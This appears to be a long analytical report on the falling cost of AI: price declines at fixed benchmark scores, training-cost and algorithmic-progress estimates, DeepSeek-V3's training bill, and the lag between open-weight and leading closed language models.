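Running a smaller model takes less arithmetic and less reading from memory. Distillation and longer training let small models reach scores that once required large ones, and most record-low prices in Epoch AI's series came about this way. Llama 3.1 8B, which matched GPT-4 on HumanEval for 10 cents, has 8 billion weights.

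A mixture-of-experts model gets part of that saving while staying large. Many of its layers are split into blocks called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model with 80 billion weights might use 8 billion for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic roughly tenfold. But in a batch of 50 customers' requests, the tokens go to different experts, so the chips still read most of the weights. The design therefore helps mainly in large batches, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

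Among the open models that Gundlach and colleagues compared on GPQA Diamond, dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were the best value at low scores but levelled off at about 60% correct. Mixture-of-experts models were better value above that, but they also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes k guesses, then:

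average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

If each guess has a 0.8 chance of being accepted and the small model guesses four tokens at a time, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens instead of one, and the checking rule can guarantee the same quality. The saving is smaller in practice because the small model takes compute to run and rejected guesses waste computation. Large batches leave little spare computing capacity for this extra work, so the savings from speculative decoding and batching don't simply multiply.

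Closed developers mostly don't publish which of these methods they use, so outsiders can't divide a fall in their prices among them.

### Thirteenfold a year

The most recent large series is also from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score at each date on five tests of mathematics, science and games, counting the full cost of running a model on each question. The full report behind that article, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the figure for the period since 2023.

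Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence supports a similar rate back to November 2021, when GPT-3 went on general sale. The older Epoch AI data fit this. GPT-3 then cost $60 per million tokens, and by October 2024 a much better model cost 7 cents, so the price fell by a factor of 10 to 11 a year.

Their main example is far from typical. They report that OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question less than 18 months later, a 725-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. The starting model may also be wrong. The article dates o3 to 31 January 2025, but that is when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, and Epoch AI's own capability data dates o3 to 16 April.

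The rate of decline varies less between tests here than in the 2025 series. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The rate depends more on how long ago a model first reached the score than on the test. The cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

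This slowdown helps explain why the other estimates differ. Epoch AI's 900-fold rate covers the first seven months after GPT-4o set its score. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, models had reached the top band recently and the bottom band long before. Harder scores also tend to have been reached more recently, so either age or difficulty could explain the gap between 31 and 1.7.

Roodman and Bye compare AI with four earlier technologies. They say its price has fallen 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. This must be a comparison of logarithms, because dividing AI's annual factor of 13 by 18 would give batteries a factor below 1, which would mean their price had risen. The annual factor for batteries is therefore 13^(1/18), or about 1.15. The same conversion gives the other figures in this table.

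| Technology | How many times faster AI's price has fallen | Implied annual factor | Implied annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | – | 13 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 1.15 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 1.05 | 5% |

The price of a fixed language-model score falls about as much in a quarter as the price of DNA sequencing fell in a year. This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because much of the demand for AI moves on to better models, and few buyers in 2026 want GPT-3's answers at any price. A kilowatt-hour of electricity, by contrast, was the same product in 1970 as in 1900, and people kept wanting it.

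### Following the whole market

Someone who doesn't always buy the cheapest adequate model will see a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how quickly list prices fell across the whole market, using 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 test scores. Zhu combined the scores into a single measure of capability, θ, and fitted:

log(price) = α + β × θ + δ(month) + error

The month terms track the price of a model of constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and use it for goods such as computers, which improve each year. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), or a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

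The average price of the models on sale actually rose a little. The fall comes entirely from their higher capability:

change at constant capability = change in average price − value of the gain in capability

−0.51 = 0.07 − 0.58

Zhu also followed the prices of individual models, which fell by only 7% a year. This is the price trend for a customer who keeps using the same model.

Newly released models brought the price down in steps. February and September 2025 together account for half of the total fall, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026. An earlier version of Zhu's paper put the annual rate at 0.73 rather than 0.51 because it included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source.

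### Why the estimates disagree

The table compares the series. Erol and colleagues measure cost per success when a buyer can also turn to a human expert, and their figures are given as Gundlach and colleagues report them. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the company CatalystNeuro, analyzes Artificial Analysis' data on cost per task. WeirdML is a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The cost of a given score on it has halved roughly every two months, or fallen by a factor of about 64 a year.

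| Series | Period | What it prices | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest tokens at each score | 9 to 900 |
| Erol and colleagues | – | A correct answer, with an expert as fallback | 3.2 on AIME 2024, 24.5 on MATH 500 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | A whole test, best-value models | 4.7 to 11.7 |
| WeirdML | – | Cheapest run at each score | about 64 |
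| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to mid-2026 | Cheapest route to each score | 13 |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to Aug 2026 | Cheapest task at each level | about 30 |
| Zhu | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | All listed tokens, adjusted for capability | 1.7 |

Zhu's figure is low partly because the index counts a little-used model as much as a popular one. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, Zhu found that prices fell by a factor of 7 a year without weights and by a factor of more than 20 when weighted by tokens used. These data cover only one year and one marketplace, but they suggest that active buyers found much larger savings than the average listing offered.

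Part of the gap remains even when only the cheapest listings are compared. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 2.3 among the top quarter. Roodman and Bye also let the buyer choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and a newer model may need far fewer tokens for the same score. A series based on prices per token doesn't include that saving.

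More tokens can also have the opposite effect. Gundlach and colleagues give the long output of reasoning models as one reason their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had checked its own data for this problem and found, as quoted by the blog Simian Words, that the cost of running the tests had "declined similarly to prices per token". Both can be right, because reasoning models were still new when Epoch AI published its series in March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute their lower estimates to having almost ten times as many models per test and to leaving out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

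Zhu could not tell whether the quality-adjusted price per completed task had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI series, so Zhu's result doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall.

The estimated rate of decline can depend heavily on how an analyst fits the line. On Aider Polyglot, a test of coding in several languages, an ordinary fit gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a factor of about 30 a year. That fit assumes that all the scatter is in the costs. For the same models, a fit that assumes all the scatter is in the dates gives a halving time of 1.03 months, or a factor of more than 3,000 a year.

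### Questions that models may have seen

All these series are accurate only if equal scores mean equal ability. Scores stop being comparable if the test questions have leaked into the training data, which is known as contamination. An old test is more likely to have leaked into the training data of newer models than of older ones. A cheap new model might therefore match GPT-4's score while being less capable, and the price of GPT-4's level of ability would seem to fall faster than it did.

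Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten tests that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. If a test has leaked, later models should do better on it than their results on other tests would predict. Six of the nine tests that Zhu could check behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so would a real change in what developers train models to do.

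Removing the six suspect tests hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced how steeply price rises with capability. In the simplest version of the calculation, a model one standard deviation more capable has a price 2.7 times as high when all ten tests count, and 1.6 times as high without the six. The average model on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations either way, so that improvement is worth much less when the six are removed, and the estimated fall in price drops from 59% a year to 32%. In the version that Zhu chose in advance, it drops from 40% to 29%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

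Nobody has repeated this check on the faster series. Chatbot Arena gives some reassurance, because its users write their own questions, which developers can't have trained on. The price of matching GPT-4's rating there fell by a factor of more than 50 per year, faster than the price of matching its scores on MMLU or GPQA Diamond. But the ratings come from users' votes, which a small model can win by learning to write in a style that people like.

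### Prices that may not reflect costs

List prices can change differently from what buyers pay and from sellers' costs. Zhu notes that large customers negotiate discounts that never become public. Prices paid fell faster than list prices if those discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank.

Sellers may also be charging less than their costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price may come from subsidies to users. He expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses added back. But the losses also include the cost of training new models, so a company can lose a lot of money overall and still earn a profit on every token.

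Subsidies are less likely to distort the price trend for open-weight models, because a company that only hosts other developers' models has less reason to sell below cost for years. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of open models at a fixed score still fell by a factor of more than 4 a year, so subsidies are unlikely to explain most of the fall up to late 2025.

The following year is harder to interpret. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices fell sharply in the months before October. A month later, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rental prices had risen over the year, so cheaper chips can't explain the fall in token prices. Providers must have served more tokens per GPU-hour or accepted lower margins, and the prices alone don't show which.

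Leading developers, as well as open models and small rivals, can lower the price of an old score. GPT-5.6 Luna, in Roodman and Bye's example, is OpenAI's own product. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concluded that open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because the leaders keep making each level of capability cheaper themselves. Lower prices help them keep customers, but they earn less from each customer who is satisfied with an old level.

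### The price of the best score

While the price of matching an old score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test. The second range is rough because Gundlach and colleagues base it on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests. In an extreme case, running o3 at its highest setting cost OpenAI about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

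Some of the progress in scores came from spending more to run the models. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, scores rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, enough to take a model from 50% to 79%. With the cost of the test held constant, they rose by 0.68 a year, enough to take it from 50% to 66%. Extra spending explains a much smaller part of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on those tests benefited more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers and doesn't directly make it more expensive to run.

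### Extending the lines

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate. A job that costs $100 today would cost $36 in two years at Zhu's rate, about $3.60 at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for GPQA Diamond, and 59 cents at Roodman and Bye's. If prices fell 900-fold a year, it would cost about a hundredth of a cent.

The rate a forecaster uses should depend on how long ago models first reached the performance level. If models could already do the job two years ago, Roodman and Bye's figures suggest starting from 4.7-fold a year, not 13-fold, and the job would still cost at least $4.50 after another two years. A newly possible job should get cheaper much faster at first. If the rate slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the cost falls about 350-fold. If the rate stayed at 75-fold, the cost would fall more than 5,600-fold.

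A forecast also assumes that developers will keep releasing cheap models that reach the level, since existing models rarely change in price. The seven months in which Zhu found no fall in price show that such releases can pause. Thinner margins can lower the price only until it reaches the cost of serving the model, and rounding weights to fewer bits can't continue for long, because four-bit weights have few bits left to remove. Better training methods have no such obvious limit, but nothing guarantees how fast they will improve.

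The cost of running the best model can't keep rising this fast for long. At 3- to 18-fold a year, a test that costs $100 to run on today's leading model would cost between $900 and $32,400 on the leading model two years from now. Epoch AI has argued that expensive inference may not hold AI back for long, because the price of a given level of capability falls so quickly. If that price fell 13-fold a year, a puzzle that cost $3,000 to solve would cost about $18 two years later.

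## How fast the cost of training to a fixed level has fallen

Stable Diffusion drew attention in 2022 because it cost so little to train. A developer can make a language model cheaper to use by spending more on training, so falling prices for using these models are a poor guide to whether training has become cheaper. To measure the cost of training, researchers fix a level of performance and estimate how much computation each year's methods needed to reach it.

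The bill for a training run has three parts:

cost = operations needed / operations per GPU-hour × price of a GPU-hour

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) needed for training. The cost also depends on the chips and how well the developer uses them. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, lists better silicon, arithmetic with fewer bits, designs that run only part of a network, and software that keeps the chips busy as sources of efficiency. Keeping chips busy gets harder as they get faster and clusters grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company may need a lot of engineering just to keep its chips as busy as before, which looks like no progress from outside.

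### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to choose an old result and find the smallest training run that matched it in each later year. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, other networks could reach its accuracy with 1/44 of the computation. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

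Few language tests have lasted long enough for this, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author was Anson Ho, used loss instead. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 25%, the loss is 1.39, and if p is always 50%, it is 0.69. Loss depends on a model's size and its training data roughly as follows:

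loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The researchers used data from 230 models to fit a version of this equation in which the same N and D give a lower loss each year. The computation needed to reach a given loss fell about 20,000-fold in nine years, or threefold a year.

This fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, but some have better methods than others. If those developers also have the most computation, the fit can't easily separate the two advantages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, and calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

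Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to use tests even though each one soon becomes too easy. They gave every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted these to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 1.65 and a slope of 1, GPT-4 would score about 49% and GPT-5 about 73%. The scale therefore lets us compare two models even if they never took the same test. The training computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

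| Source | Fixed level | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012 to 2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text | about 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on many tests | about 6 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Four estimates pooled, one from inference | 2.5 (range 1.5 to 7.5) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all stages of training | 10 (range 2 to 50) |
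| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Artificial Analysis' index of test scores | 16 to 60 |

The higher figures mostly measure something broader. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, drew trend lines through the models that reached each score with the least training computation. Those models may have learned from a stronger model's outputs, or their developers may have tuned them to the tests. Both help a follower, but neither means a leader could have trained its own model for less. The loss-based estimates are too narrow, because they omit everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text.

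OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on the general-knowledge test MMLU. From this direct comparison, Epoch AI calculates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. A factor of 3 to 6 a year is a reasonable working range, though the true figure could well lie outside it.

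### What the laboratories published in late 2026

Outsiders have to estimate how much computation most leading models took to train, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that their estimates have been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to a Chinese report on the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If outside estimates for the newest models are too high, estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on them are probably too low.

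Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In November, Pachocki had published the loss of 13 OpenAI models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain analysed the models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

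A somewhat larger fall in loss can be equivalent to a much larger increase in computation. If the removable part of the loss is 0.5 and is inversely proportional to the sixth root of computation, which is roughly what standard scaling laws imply, then with unchanged methods a fall of 0.022 would take 1.3 times the computation, and a fall of 0.156 would take 9.4 times. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of the removable part.

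A larger training run lowers the loss just as better methods do, so the losses don't show that reaching an old level suddenly became cheaper. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and spare computing power at once. The earlier figures fit this account, since loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which may have distorted the comparison, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small.

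Loss also doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). METR researchers have since suggested that loss and capability can also diverge because models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

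### Training GPT-2 again

Retraining an old model avoids most of these problems. The longest public record of this is for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since led two open projects to match GPT-2. He estimates that the original model cost about $43,000 to train.

| Date | Run | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 32 of Google's TPU v3 units | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
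| July 2024 | Karpathy's llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy's nanochat | 8 H100s | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 2 hours | $48 |

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell almost 900-fold in about seven years, or 2.6-fold a year. The 2024 run largely copied GPT-2's design, while the 2026 runs used a modern design and only had to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Much of the saving between January and March came from a better training dataset. As with the cheap image models, the low cost depends on earlier work that others had already paid for.

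The NanoGPT speedrun better isolates the effect of training methods, because every entrant uses the same eight H100s. Entrants race to train a small model to a fixed loss. They set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. The record time fell from 45 minutes to about three in the first eight months. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach values the contest because entrants fully document every record. But they tune their code to this one small task, and the winning techniques may not help with a large model.

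### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known low training cost for a large model comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 gives a training time of 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta had used about 31 million hours on H100 chips, roughly eleven times as many, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched or beat Meta's on most of the tests in the report. Part of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token.

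DeepSeek states in its report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the whole cost of developing the model. The figure also excludes salaries, data, and the cost of training R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in the final stage. DeepSeek owned its chips, so the figure is what renting them would have cost, not what the company paid. The $600,000 figure for Stable Diffusion also excludes earlier research, experiments, salaries, and data.

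American companies' costs were closer to DeepSeek-V3's than the reaction at the time suggested. Anthropic said that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months after DeepSeek-V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025). Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the same cost per operation, the computation for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, and most of the 2026 Claude models would have cost less.

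### A $100 million model after three years

Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, grows by a factor of 1.3 or 1.43 a year, depending on how one reads Epoch AI's estimate. A factor of 1.37, between the two, doubles what a dollar buys in 2.2 years. If better methods contribute a further factor of 3 or 6 a year, the cost of training to a fixed level falls by a factor of 4.1 or 8.2 a year.

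| | Hardware alone | With methods at 3 a year | With methods at 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| After one year | $73 million | $24 million | $12 million |
| After two years | $53 million | $5.9 million | $1.5 million |
| After three years | $39 million | $1.4 million | $180,000 |

Doubling the yearly rate for methods changes the estimated cost after three years by a factor of eight, so anyone forecasting when a small company could afford to train today's leading model should give a wide range. The hardware rate is also an average over many years. GPU rental prices rose during 2026, so a developer who rented that year would have gained nothing from the long-run fall in hardware costs.

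These figures cover only the final training run. A follower that must rediscover the methods also has to pay for experiments, and a company without enough engineers may not be able to rediscover them at any price.

The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level has fallen more slowly than the rates in either column. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.37 to the 2.6-fold annual fall, methods contributed a factor of only about 1.9. GPT-2 may be unusual, but there is also evidence that methods improve more slowly for small models in general.

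### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small language models one at a time and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently do the same job.

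The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different, because its value grew with the size of the run. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. For a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and at the scale of leading models in 2017 the trend implies about 77 times. Extended to 2023, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined add up to a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer accounts for 352 of this and a better balance between model size and data for another 3.7. Since the factors multiply, their shares have to be taken in logarithms:

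ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 0.88

On this account, 88% of the progress came from two ideas whose benefits grew with the training budget, and small developers gained far less than the headline rates imply. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer.

The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, well short of the scale that matters, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of computation. The experiments also leave out most of the effect of better data. The NanoGPT records are another reason for doubt because they show large savings on a small model within months, although some of those savings came from faster software rather than fewer operations.

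Even if the finding is right, it applies more to developers of small models than to those who copy large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A university training at the smaller scale would hardly notice the improvement, but a company reproducing a model of the larger size would still save most of its training bill.

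Scale can also inflate a company's own estimate of its efficiency gain. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the new methods with 10^25 operations only match what the old methods would have achieved with 2.5 × 10^25, the gain at that scale is 2.5-fold. The second figure is more relevant to a follower.

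### Spending more on training to serve for less

A developer can make a model cheaper to serve by training a smaller one on more data, and the loss equation shows the limits of this approach. Suppose that α and β are both a third, which is close to published estimates, and that half of the original model's removable loss comes from its limited size and half from its limited data. Training computation is proportional to N × D.

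| Model size | Data needed | Training computation | Computation per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 1/4 |
| 1/8 | no amount is enough | – | 1/8 |

Halving the model's size raises the cost of training by only 23%. If the original run cost $100 million, the smaller model is worth making when the developer expects to spend more than about $47 million on serving the original. Going from half to a quarter of the size adds $233 million to the training cost, which is worthwhile only if serving the original would cost more than about $930 million. At an eighth of the size, the model's size alone accounts for as much loss as the original had in total, so extra data can't compensate.

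Developers therefore often make popular models smaller and train them for longer than they would if they only wanted to reach the same score at the lowest training cost. This makes training look less efficient than it could be, so comparing training costs can hide progress. A developer can also do the opposite, spending less on training and letting the model reason for longer at each use, which suits a model with few customers.

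### Public methods and secret ones

Cheap image models arrived quickly because researchers published nearly everything needed to build them, including the compression, captioning and masking methods and usually the weights. Language-model developers also had public foundations, including the transformer and the rule for balancing model size against training data. Developers still publish methods openly. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a discussion post, lists techniques that open developers have documented and credits one, the Muon optimiser, with roughly halving the computation needed.

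Data is harder to copy. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most of the recent gains, partly because architectures have changed too little to account for them. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs and are almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would mean a millionfold gain between them. Developers now filter, rewrite and generate their training text. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and publish little of it.

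The companies clearly think their methods are worth protecting. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

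It is less clear how large an advantage these secrets give. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how the performance of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 related to their training computation, release date and developer. Among the strongest models, computation explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Among weaker ones, the developer mattered much more, and some companies could reliably make small models more efficiently than others. Efficiency also varied within companies, in some cases by more than 40-fold between two models.

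This suggests that a rival with enough chips could get close to the leaders without their secrets. But the result relies on outside estimates of computation, and Kaplan says such estimates have been too high for Claude. If they were too high mainly for the leading models, the analysis would attribute to computation some gains that came from better methods. The analysis also ends in 2025, before most of the faster fall in OpenAI's loss.

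Even if secrecy only slowed the spread of methods, it would still affect cost. If a leader's methods improved sixfold a year and public methods threefold, then after two years the leader could remake its $100 million model for $1.5 million, while a follower using public methods would pay $5.9 million. That is four times as much as the leader would pay, but still a small fraction of the original cost.

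## How soon open-weight language models match the leaders

People predicted that other models would catch up with the leading language models well before anyone had measured how fast. In March 2023, Willison (2023) wrote in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* that language models had reached the point image models had reached the previous August. Meta had just given researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models, and within days someone had posted the weights publicly online. Georgi Gerganov, a developer, then wrote a program that ran the models on a laptop by rounding each weight to four bits. This shrank the 13-billion-parameter version from about 26 gigabytes to just under 8. Meta had reported that this version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most tests.

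Willison expected language models to improve quickly once people could run and alter them, and two days later he had an example. Researchers at Stanford had spent under $600 training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples made with one of OpenAI's models, and they reported that it behaved much like OpenAI's model. Willison didn't forecast the effect on profits, and he thought LLaMA would probably end up as a proof of concept because its licence ruled out commercial use.

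In a memo that leaked from Google in May 2023, a senior engineer went much further, arguing that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's and that Google couldn't win either. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau.

His case relied heavily on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction made from two thin tables of numbers:

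new weights = old weights + B × A

A 4,096 by 4,096 table of old weights contains 16.8 million numbers. If the correction to it is the product of two smaller tables, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, only 65,536 numbers need training, or 1/256 as many. People could make such a correction for about $100, share it, and combine it with other people's. Sernau concluded that many small improvements to small models would outpace a large company's occasional retraining of a giant one. He also asked who would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. He cited Stable Diffusion as a precedent because it had attracted plugins, marketplaces and user interfaces that DALL-E never got.

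The evidence that the open models were about as good as ChatGPT was weak. When people compared ChatGPT with an open model named Koala, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, so ChatGPT could still have won nearly half the comparisons outright. Another open model, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had also already released GPT-4, which was considerably stronger than the version of ChatGPT in these comparisons.

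### Counting the lag in months

The usual measure of the open-weight lag needs only two dates, as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, explains:

lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first scored as high

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index of test scores from Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the best open model was 93 days behind. A lag measured only on release days is therefore shorter than the average lag that users of open models experience.

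The measure also covers only the levels that open models have already reached. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above the best open model. Nobody knows how long open models will take to reach 368. The lag measured that day was 93 days, and it would have been the same even if they turn out to need two years.

Epoch AI uses its own index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. In October 2025 it found that the best open models were three months behind the leaders on average, or 7 points. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. It compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same 8 points can correspond to four months in one case and more than eight in the other because the leaders' scores rise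 in jumps. The gap in points is the distance to the newest leader, while the lag in months depends on when some earlier leader passed the open model's score.

A small change in a score can also shift the lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 150.0 about three months before that. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 instead, and its lag would have been more than eight months rather than five. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 is larger than 1.6 points, so the change from three months to four is not evidence of a trend.

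Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months using METR's data on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the lag converts to a ratio:

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

When the leading closed model can complete half of 12-hour tasks, the best open model can complete half of tasks that take about 7 hours.

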